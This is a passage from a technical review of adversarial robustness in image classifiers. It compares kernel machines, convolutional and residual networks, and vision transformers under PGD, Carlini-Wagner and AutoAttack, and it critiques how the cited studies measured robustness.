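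The summary of these results contradicts itself. It first says that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It then says that they beat the fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by up to 4%, but that LeNet, a convolutional network, was comparable to them under $\ell_2$ attacks and more robust under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

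This is roughly what one would expect from Fawzi and colleagues' measurements. For images of airplanes and automobiles with a norm of 1, changing the kernel changed the average distance to the decision boundary by at most 0.03. A Gaussian or Laplacian kernel compares images pixel by pixel, so it can assign a very low similarity to two photographs of the same object in slightly different positions. Pixel-by-pixel comparison works better for clothes and characters centred on a black background, which are the images on which kernel machines did best. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only datasets simple enough for kernel machines to compete on. They tested no vision transformers, so their ranking of kernel machines and networks does not cover them.

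### How much of this fits with Wang's thesis

Much of the disagreement between Wang and Yadav and colleagues comes from the models they tested. Wang tested linear and Gaussian SVMs, while most of the large advantages in Yadav and colleagues' preprint are for Laplacian kernels or logistic regression. The preprint allows a direct comparison between a Gaussian SVM and LeNet on KMNIST, where the SVM is slightly worse at almost every perturbation budget, which fits Wang's conclusion. The two works also address somewhat different questions. Classifiers can fail in similar ways at different perturbation sizes, and by 55/255 both SVMs and LeNet had lost almost all their accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST.

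The Fashion-MNIST results are harder to reconcile. The Gaussian SVM, the kind of model Wang found fragile, kept 50.7% accuracy at 8/255, while LeNet kept 26.9%. Yadav and colleagues credit proper tuning, but they tuned for clean accuracy, as most people would, so it is not clear what Wang would have done differently. Running Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack on these SVMs would show whether the 24-point gap comes from the position of the boundary or the direction of the gradient.

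## Convolutional and residual networks

LeNet, VGG, ResNet and WideResNet all slide filters across an image, but they differ in depth, pooling, normalisation and shortcut connections. Any of these differences could bring the decision boundary closer to an image, and most comparisons change several at once. The clearest theory concerns weight sharing, the use of the same weights at every position, which all four networks have in common.

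### Shift invariance and a single dot

Many networks apply global average pooling after the last convolutional layer, which averages each filter's responses over all positions. If the filters also move one pixel at a time and wrap around the edges, an image gets exactly the same scores after any circular shift, in which pixels that leave one side return on the other. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this invariance can make a network easier to fool.

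In the simplest example, one class has a single image of a white dot on a grey background, and the other has a single image of a black dot at the same place on the same background. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. A linear classifier that can use position puts all its weight on the dot's pixel. The attacker then has to turn the dot grey to reach the decision boundary, so the $\ell_2$ boundary distance is 1.

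Now suppose the classifier must give every circular shift of an image the same label. Over all $d$ shifts $x^s$ of an image, each pixel value meets each weight exactly once, so the average score (leaving out the constant $b$) is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_s w \cdot x^s = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

This average depends on the image only through its total brightness, whatever the weights. Singla and colleagues prove that equal weights give the widest margin, and that a linear classifier can separate the shifted classes only if every image in one class has a higher total than every image in the other. The dots meet this condition with totals of 1 and −1, but the $\ell_2$ boundary distance falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for a 28×28 image. The $\ell_\infty$ distance falls from 1 to $1/d$, about a sixth of a grey level in an image file of that size, because darkening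 all 784 pixels by 1/784 cancels out the dot.

Singla and colleagues show that some neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly when trained on two opposite images, $x$ and $-x$. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a kernel machine, whose kernel (the neural tangent kernel) depends on the network's architecture. The kernel of a two-layer fully connected network gives a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $x$. The kernel of a two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling gives one perpendicular to the constant image, so the label depends only on total brightness. Finite-width networks behaved similarly. The average $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to fool the fully connected network was close to 1, compared with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the convolutional one.

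### From dots to photographs

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with networks that had one convolutional layer and global average pooling. Clean accuracy was similar, but the fully connected networks kept more accuracy under attack, especially at large budgets.

Their best-controlled experiment varied only the padding around MNIST digits. The network had 1,000 filters, each the size of the whole image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected with 1,000 hidden units. Wrap-around padding lets the same filters slide, and the network averages their responses. The share of random shifts that left the label unchanged rose from 18% without padding to 98% with 28 pixels of padding, and the more invariant networks were less robust. The number of parameters stayed the same, so it cannot explain the difference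 in robustness.

The comparisons on colour images are less controlled. On SVHN, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under attack, especially at large attack budgets. On CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues compared five ResNet variants with AlexNet, an older convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers, and with a sparse three-layer fully connected network. The ResNets' predictions stayed the same after more than 75% of shifts, compared with 34.8% for AlexNet and 29.2% for the sparse network. The ResNets were again more accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell much faster as the attack budget grew.

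Shift invariance is only one possible reason for this. The ResNets were also deeper and had shortcuts. The sparse network uses fewer connections, and at least for linear classifiers, using fewer pixels helps against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The attack also used only ten PGD steps from one random start, so it may have missed nearby decision boundaries in some models.

Convolution itself may not make a network vulnerable. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Yadav and colleagues, LeNet resisted $\ell_\infty$ attacks better than the kernel machines, which were mostly more resistant than the fully connected networks. LeNet shares weights across positions, but like AlexNet it ends in fully connected layers, which can still use position. LeNet's result therefore fits Singla and colleagues' argument, which concerns invariance rather than weight sharing.

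Invariance can even improve robustness. Singla and colleagues built two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. In the first, every signal was a random vector perpendicular to all the others. The second contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to fool each network.

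| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shifts of even one random vector can span the whole space, but shifting a wave produces only a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so the two classes stay as far apart as before. On the waves, the convolutional network was two to three times as robust as the fully connected one.

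Singla and colleagues used a third dataset to separate the effect of the margin from that of the number of dimensions. They gave all signals in a class a common component and increased its size from 0 to 0.3. With 200 signals per class, the perturbation needed to fool a fully connected network rose from 0.060 to 0.170, close to the 0.181 needed with 50 signals. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness by shrinking the margin. If so, the effect depends on the dataset, and a result for centred digits may not hold for photographs in which the object can be anywhere.

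### Stripes instead of dots

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, ran a similar toy experiment that included a transformer. One class was a single image of a vertical black stripe on grey, and the other was the same stripe turned horizontal. The images were 224×224 pixels, much larger than those in CIFAR-10. They used two attacks to search for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that would change the label. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) minimises the perturbation's size together with a penalty for leaving the label unchanged. The other attack was DDN, which Singla and colleagues had used on the dots.

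| Network | Parameters | C&W | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 4.59 million | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 4.82 million | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| Vision transformer | 4.88 million | 27.82 | 59.99 |

Each figure is an upper bound on the boundary distance, so the smaller of the two is the better estimate. By that measure, the transformer was only 11% more robust than the fully connected network, and DDN's figure of 59.99 mostly reflects a poor search. The convolutional network misclassified images at about half the perturbation needed for either the transformer or the fully connected network.

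The perturbations also looked different: the attack added one faint stripe of the other class through the centre of the image for the fully connected network, but stripes all over the image for the convolutional network. This would be expected if a stripe has the same effect on the convolutional network wherever it appears. Benz and colleagues call the link to shift invariance vague, and it is hard to claim more from two training images.

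For the two stripes, the convolutional network's disadvantage was a factor of two, whereas the dot formula would give a factor of 224 at this image size. The stripes have the same total brightness, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate them, and the convolutional network had to respond to their orientation.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the values in each channel, which is the grid of responses from one filter. During training, it subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale $a$ and shift $c$:

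$$\hat{z} = a \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + c$$

At test time, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are usually fixed averages from training, so the layer is linear and multiplies the gradient by $a/\sigma$.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) report in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation reduced robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets. Replacing batch normalisation with weight decay removed the link between vulnerability and the number of input dimensions. They say their results agree with a theoretical analysis in which batch normalisation makes gradients explode.

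As with linear classifiers, a large gradient alone does not bring the boundary closer. But batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, so channels that vary little between images gain influence. With $a = 1$, a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes ten times larger, while one with a standard deviation of 1 stays the same. Tanay and Griffin found that linear SVMs became fragile when they relied on directions in which the digits vary little, and the same could happen in networks with batch normalisation. Weight decay counteracts this reliance in linear models, which may be why it was a good substitute for batch normalisation.

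*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the vulnerability more to how batch normalisation estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Adversarial images have different channel statistics from clean ones, so averages taken from clean images do not fit them. As evidence, the paper cites Xie and colleagues, who trained successfully on both kinds of image by using separate batch normalisation layers for each. It also proposes a modified layer meant to remove the weakness.

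Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the attacked images could distinguish the two explanations. This should restore much of the accuracy if poor estimates are the main problem, but far less if the trained filters themselves rely on fragile patterns. The attack would also have to be rerun against the recomputed layer, since an attack on the original layer could fail merely because the network had changed.

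### Pooling and activation functions

A network could be as shift invariant as one with average pooling and much more robust on the dot images. One such network would score an image by adding its largest and smallest pixel values. The white dot then scores 1 and the black dot −1, wherever they are. The smallest attack that brings the white dot's score to zero lowers the dot by 0.5 and another pixel by 0.5, which is an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.71 at any image size. A convolutional network can compute this score with two one-pixel filters and global max pooling, which keeps only each filter's largest response. Shift invariance therefore does not force the decision boundary to be close to the images. The fragile solution came from averaging, together with training that found a linear rule.

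Max pooling is worse with other images. If one class is entirely white and the other entirely black, at 28×28 pixels, a classifier that averages the pixels has an $\ell_2$ boundary distance of 28, because the attacker must turn the whole image grey. The classifier that adds the largest and smallest values has a distance of only about 2, because turning one white pixel black is enough. Max pooling lets the attacker create a false feature in a single place, which average pooling would dilute along with any small real features. The better choice depends on whether the useful evidence is concentrated or spread out.

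A network's activation function affects gradient attacks as well as the decision boundary. Tanh units saturate, or flatten out, for large inputs. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so five such units in a row shrink the gradient by a factor of about ten billion. A gradient attack may then stall or follow the few unsaturated units, even if a boundary is nearby. ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, cause less of this problem because their slope is 1 whenever they are active. A comparison between an old tanh LeNet and a ReLU network could therefore make LeNet look more robust than it is. Yadav and colleagues avoided this by using ReLU units in their LeNet.

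### Skip connections and the input gradient

Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$, the function whose output residual block $i$ adds to its input, and $v$ the gradient of the score with respect to the last block's output. With two blocks, the gradient at the input of the first is

$$(I + J_1)^\top (I + J_2)^\top v = v + J_1^\top v + J_2^\top v + J_1^\top J_2^\top v$$

Without the shortcuts, only the last term remains. With them, the gradient $v$ also reaches the input directly, and every subset of blocks adds a path of its own. (Real ResNets begin with an ordinary convolution and change resolution a few times, so the direct path has some interruptions.)

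Suppose there are ten blocks and each $J_i$ can multiply a vector's length by at most 0.5. Without shortcuts, the gradient shrinks to at most 0.001 of its original length. With shortcuts, its length can be anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times the original. Gradient length is a poor guide to boundary distance, so the upper end of this range does not show that residual networks are much easier to fool.

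Take a ReLU network without constant terms. Doubling every pixel value doubles its score $f$, with or without shortcuts, and it follows that $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. DeepFool's first estimate of the boundary distance is then

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2} = \lVert x \rVert_2 \, |\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. The gradient's length has dropped out, so shortcuts can change this estimate only by changing the gradient's direction. Constant terms and batch normalisation make the relation inexact, but the lesson is the same. A residual network with larger gradients may have larger score differences too.

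The direct path through the shortcuts also makes gradient-based attacks more reliable. In a deep plain network, gradients can become too small or distorted for PGD to use. A weak attack may therefore make the network with shortcuts look more vulnerable than the plain one when it only has more usable gradients.

A controlled test of how shortcut connections affect adversarial robustness would compare networks with and without them at the same depth, width, normalisation and clean accuracy. Matching clean accuracy is difficult at large depths because very deep networks without shortcuts are hard to train, and a drop in clean accuracy can itself change robustness. Comparing a ResNet with LeNet does not isolate the effect of shortcuts, because the two networks also differ in depth, size and normalisation.

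Evidence from ImageNet is indirect because its images are much larger. Singla and colleagues found AlexNet much more robust on ImageNet than versions of VGG without batch normalisation. Neither network has shortcuts or batch normalisation, so a large gap in robustness can arise without either. Benz and colleagues note that the ResNets, transformers and MLP-Mixers they compared all have shortcuts, so having shortcuts cannot explain the differences between those families. Shortcuts may still affect how well adversarial examples transfer to other models.

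### WideResNet against LeNet

Yadav and colleagues compared LeNet with WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of filters per layer. They attacked both with PGD. Maximum perturbation sizes are given in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, in units of 1/255.

| Budget | Fashion-MNIST, WideResNet | LeNet | KMNIST, WideResNet | LeNet | QMNIST, WideResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
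| 0 | 93.6% | 90.5% | 98.6% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 55.7% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 26.9% | 95.0% | 87.3% | 98.3% | 96.4% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 9.0% | 84.2% | 80.2% | 96.7% | 93.4% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 30.7% | 57.6% | 75.9% | 79.7% |
| 32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 35.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the WideResNet's accuracy advantage had disappeared by a perturbation budget of 1/255, and at 4/255 it was 42 percentage points behind the smaller network. Yadav and colleagues report that on all three datasets, the WideResNet was more accurate on clean images but lost accuracy faster as the budget grew.

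That description fits the other two datasets only at large budgets. On KMNIST, the WideResNet lost 3.6 points between 0 and 8/255, while LeNet lost 8.2. On QMNIST, it lost half as many points as LeNet up to 12/255. Its lead at those budgets was therefore not due only to higher clean accuracy. At larger budgets its accuracy fell sharply, by 83 points on KMNIST between 12/255 and 32/255. For most images, its decision boundary seems to lie within that range of distances, whereas LeNet's distances vary more, with more images misclassified at small perturbations and more still classified correctly at large ones.

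This also weakens Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that their finding in favour of kernel machines over LeNet carries over to larger convolutional networks. It does on Fashion-MNIST, and at large perturbation budgets elsewhere. But on KMNIST at 8/255, the WideResNet kept 95.0%, compared with 86.7% for Laplacian ridge regression, and it was still slightly ahead at 12/255. At small budgets on characters and digits, the case for kernel machines is weaker against the WideResNet than against LeNet.

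A standard WideResNet has batch normalisation, shortcuts and global average pooling, all of which LeNet lacks, so the comparison does not show which component is responsible. Severe gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results, since PGD reduced the WideResNet's accuracy to nearly zero on all three datasets. Other attacks might still lower both models' accuracy at small budgets.

### Recent rankings and weak attacks

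Some recent comparisons cover more networks but give less reliable rankings. Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, attacked six ordinarily trained convolutional networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, or 25.5/255. BIM in the table is essentially PGD without the random start. These are five of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Network | Clean accuracy | One gradient-sign step | PGD | BIM |
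|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.1% | 61.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| ResNet101 | 95.6% | 64.4% | 46.9% | 45.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 93.8% | 58.4% | 43.1% | 42.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.2% | 48.1% | 26.3% | 40.9% |
| AlexNet | 89.1% | 30.9% | 37.2% | 21.9% |

At face value, the ResNets are among the most robust and AlexNet is among the least, the reverse of Singla and colleagues' ranking. But PGD with 100 steps did worse against AlexNet than a single-step attack, which should not happen. PGD's failure was clearer on MNIST, where AlexNet kept 100% accuracy under PGD but only 64.1% after one step and 29.7% under BIM.

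The PGD attack also appears to have changed the images too little. Pham and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels for the PGD and C&W images, meaning a typical change of less than about 0.032 per pixel, under a third of the budget. Their formula for generating PGD images during training takes only one small step from the original image. If the test attack did the same, it left most of its budget unused.

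A stronger attack gives a very different result at a much smaller budget. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, used standard training on CIFAR-10 to produce a ResNet20 with 92.3% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD at 8/255 made it misclassify every image it had classified correctly. Even HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels, reduced accuracy to 1.9%. It is therefore hard to believe that a ResNet50 with standard training withstands a budget three times as large on 44% of images.

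Sample size is another problem for the MNIST ranking. Pham and colleagues' MNIST accuracies are all multiples of 1/64, including 100% clean accuracy for all six networks, which suggests that they tested only 64 images. With that sample size, the 95% margin of error would be as much as 12 percentage points either way.

Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, compared a fully connected network, LeNet, another simple convolutional network, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using four white-box attacks. They found that simpler networks occasionally did better than more complex ones. In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer highlights that LeNet was more resistant than VGG11 and MobileNetV2 in some cases. Another reviewer complained that a revised draft still lacked the attack settings, though the journal accepted the paper after a further revision. LeNet's occasional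 wins are compatible with Yadav and colleagues' results, but which network does better may depend on the dataset, the budget or the attack.

*Adversarial robustness assessment*, an earlier comparison, shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. LeNet was the most vulnerable network under the paper's new black-box attacks, but DeepFool was less successful against it. ResNet and DenseNet looked much more robust under existing attacks than under the new ones. A single gradient step fooled the ResNet on 52% of images, and PGD, which repeats the step, fooled it on 55%. PGD fooled the WideResNet, also a residual network, on 89%. The small gain from repeating the step suggests that PGD may have stalled on the ResNet.

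Coppola and Lee also looked for the weak point inside a single network by replacing some of the first layer's 16 channels for a clean image with the same channels for its adversarial version. Replacing three particular channels cut accuracy by 98 points, while most other sets of three had little effect. The same channels mattered most under different attacks, and they tended to have filters with large weights. This correlation does not show that large weights cause the vulnerability. In a standard ResNet20, batch normalisation follows this layer and cancels any overall scaling of a filter, so shrinking those filters would not by itself move the decision boundary.

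## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can fool ordinarily trained transformers and convolutional networks on almost every image. The claim that transformers are more robust is based mostly on experiments with 224×224-pixel ImageNet images and budgets smaller than one grey level. Researchers disagree about how much of that advantage comes from the architecture, because the transformers were usually also trained differently.

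### How a perturbation passes through patches and attention

Let $E$ be the matrix of the linear map that turns each patch into a vector. If the attacker adds $\delta_p$ to the pixels of patch $p$, the patch's vector changes by $E\delta_p$.

Self-attention then computes three vectors from each patch's vector: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of patch $i$ and the key of patch $j$ determine how strongly patch $i$ draws on the value of patch $j$:

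$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each $i$, and $z_i$ is the output for patch $i$. Differentiating shows what a small perturbation does to that output:

$$dz_i = \sum_j a_{ij} \, dv_j + \sum_j a_{ij} (v_j - z_i) \, ds_{ij}$$

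The first sum is the altered content that patch $i$ receives from the other patches. The second comes from the change in attention weights, which makes patch $i$ draw more on some patches and less on others. A convolutional layer has only the first effect, because its weights stay fixed after training.

Suppose patch $i$ attends equally to two patches with values 1 and −1, so its output is 0. Raising the first patch's attention score by 0.2 moves the output to about 0.1, even though neither value has changed. If the attention weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the same change would move the output by less than 0.004. Attention already concentrated on one patch is therefore hard to redirect, but a change in that patch's value still changes the output by almost the same amount.

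In a vision transformer, a perturbation in one corner of the image can affect every patch after a single attention layer. In a convolutional network with 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, it spreads by only one pixel per layer. As with large gradients in residual networks, this difference alone does not show which network is easier to fool.

Backpropagation works through all these steps, as it does in a convolutional network. The exponentials in attention are smooth, and so is GELU, the activation function most vision transformers use in place of ReLU. Layer normalisation, which rescales each patch's vector by its own mean and standard deviation, is also differentiable. As in a residual network, the shortcuts carry the gradient directly back. It reaches the patch vectors, and multiplying by the transpose of $E$ turns it into a pixel gradient. Very concentrated attention can make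 part of the gradient vanish, but the path through the values remains. Some researchers have reported such vanishing in adversarially trained transformers.

### Pretrained transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked eight models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same image format but 100 classes. Three were plain vision transformers (ViTs). In their names, B means 12 layers, L means 24, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. ViT-R50 combines a transformer with a ResNet50. The two Big Transfer (BiT) models are large ResNets. Like the transformers, they were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR. ResNet-56 and ResNet-164 were not pretrained.

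Mahmood and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and, for each model and attack, 1,000 test images that the model had classified correctly. The robust accuracies below therefore start from 100%, not from clean accuracy. MIM is an iterative attack like PGD, but each step also uses part of the earlier gradients. BPDA replaces operations that have no useful gradient with smooth approximations.

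| CIFAR-10 model | Pretrained | Clean | One gradient-sign step | BPDA | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | yes | 98.6% | 37.9% | 17.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B-16 | yes | 98.9% | 39.5% | 20.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | yes | 99.1% | 56.3% | 28.7% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| ViT-R50 | yes | 98.6% | 40.8% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | yes | 97.5% | 66.0% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
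| BiT-M-R101x3 | yes | 98.7% | 85.2% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-56 | no | 92.8% | 23.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 | no | 93.8% | 29.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

| CIFAR-100 model | Clean | One gradient-sign step | BPDA | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 91.7% | 20.8% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| ViT-B-16 | 92.8% | 20.4% | 11.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 94.0% | 33.0% | 15.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
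| ViT-R50 | 91.8% | 22.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 87.4% | 36.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 91.8% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 71.6% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-164 | 74.2% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The other two attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and APGD-CE, reduced the accuracy of all eight models to 0.0% on both datasets. The few images that the transformers still classified correctly under PGD therefore reflect the limits of PGD more than the robustness of the transformers. PGD's 20 steps of 0.00155 add up to exactly 0.031, so a pixel reaches the perturbation limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

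Ranking the models by their single-step results would be misleading. BiT-M-R101x3, a convolutional network, came first in those results on CIFAR-10 with 85.2% and last on CIFAR-100 with 1.2%, although PGD broke it completely on both datasets.

Mahmood and colleagues included BPDA to check for gradient masking. BPDA did no better than ordinary PGD on any model, and RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, reduced every individual model it was run on to 30% accuracy or less. The zero accuracies under APGD-CE are stronger evidence against gradient masking, because an attack that fools the model on all 1,000 images has clearly found usable gradients.

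Mahmood and colleagues conclude that transformers are just as vulnerable to white-box attacks as the other models. That is true at this budget, but every model breaks at it, so the results can't be used to rank the models by robustness.

A finer ranking would also have to account for image size. A 32×32 CIFAR image is a single patch for ViT-B-32, so the pretrained transformers almost certainly worked on enlarged images. An attacker who perturbs a 224×224 version can change 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 for a ResNet that takes the original image. The same $\ell_\infty$ budget then gives the attacker more freedom against the transformer.

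### The advantage at very small budgets

On ImageNet, the models differ in accuracy under attack once the perturbation budget is small enough. Benz and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on publicly available models. The table lists accuracy, calculated from their attack success rates. Its last column gives the average $\ell_2$ perturbation that DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, whichever was smaller.

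| ImageNet model | Extra training data | Clean | 0.1/255 | 0.3/255 | 1/255 | Average $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 90.7% | 77.4% | 36.4% | 2.5% | 0.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 85.6% | 70.8% | 31.7% | 3.2% | 0.31 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 79.2% | 55.1% | 23.0% | 2.9% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | photographs with hashtags | 96.3% | 60.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 93.0% | 64.2% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 0.29 |

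At a budget of 0.3/255, the transformers' accuracy was between 23% and 36.4%, and the ResNet-50s' was about 10% to 14%. Benz and colleagues note that the order can reverse at the smallest budget, where the ViT-L/16 without extra data was less accurate than both ResNets. The transformer's lower accuracy on clean images explains this reversal. At that budget, it still correctly classified 70% of the images it had classified correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the ResNet-50 without extra data.

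The $\ell_2$ results are less favourable to transformers. Without extra data, the perturbation needed to fool ViT-B/16 was only 7% larger than for ResNet-50, and for ViT-L/16 it was 9% smaller.

Shao, Shi and colleagues found larger gaps with AutoAttack in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), again on ImageNet models that others had trained. Their comparison included several hybrids. Swin starts from 4×4 patches and computes attention within local windows. T2T-ViT builds its patch vectors by repeatedly merging neighbouring ones. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers.

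| ImageNet model | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 26.0% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 37.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| Swin-S/4 | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 41.9% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
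| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| ResNet18 | 70.0% | 24.9% | 14.3% | 0.4% |

The plain transformers did far better than the ResNets at 0.001, but attention is a doubtful explanation. Swin, which uses attention, did worse than ResNet18 under AutoAttack, while MLP-Mixer did more than twice as well as either ResNet without it. The plain transformers and MLP-Mixer all use 16×16 patches, so coarse patches may matter more than attention, but these models differ in too many other ways to test that idea.

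Training also made a large difference. Sharpness-aware training favors weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The same ViT-B/16 architecture, trained this way and without pretraining on a larger dataset, was 20 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

Shao and colleagues write that modern convolutional designs help close the gap to transformers. ConvNeXt's 42.4% accuracy under PGD supports this, but under AutoAttack ConvNeXt is less than three percentage points ahead of ResNet50-32x4d.

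A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, so saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file would round every pixel back to its original value and undo the attack. The results at this budget are still valid measurements of distance to the decision boundary, but an attacker who has to submit an image file would never encounter the difference they describe. At a budget of one full grey level, the transformers in Benz and colleagues' table had about 3% accuracy.

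Shao and colleagues also compared proven robustness, using randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and predicts the class that wins most often. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

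can change the prediction, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. (In practice the probabilities are estimates, so the guarantee holds with high probability.) At a radius of 0.5, ViT-S/16 had a certified accuracy of 39.7% on ImageNet and ResNet50 26.8%. But the transformer was already 17 points more accurate on noisy, denoised images without any attack. Its certified lead may therefore come from coping better with the noise and the denoiser. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, and leaves the original network's boundary distances unknown.

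Results on ImageNet are more mixed when every model is tested on the same images. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, used 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. Overall, they conclude that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, however, the ResNets were more robust than ViT-B-16 and about as robust as ViT-L-16. ViT-S-16 did best under that attack, ViT-L-16 under Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack, and the hybrids under $\ell_2$ PGD. They ran PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so some of these differences may come from incomplete attacks.

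### What pretraining contributed

Pretraining on clean images seems to do little for robustness, though no comparison isolates its effect perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained BiT models reached about 98% clean accuracy, compared with about 93% for the ordinary ResNets, but APGD-CE still made both misclassify every image. The BiT models were also much larger, so part of the gain in clean accuracy may come from size.

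On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues found that two convolutional networks pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images kept 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001, below the 13% to 14% of the ResNets without pretraining. In Benz and colleagues' results, ViT-B/16 kept 40% of its initially correct images at 0.3/255 with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 37% without it, while the ResNet-50 kept 15% without extra data. Pretraining therefore explains little of the $\ell_\infty$ gap between these two architectures. It may explain more of the $\ell_2$ gap, since the average perturbation needed to fool ViT-B/16 was 38% larger with pretraining than without it.

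### Low and high frequencies

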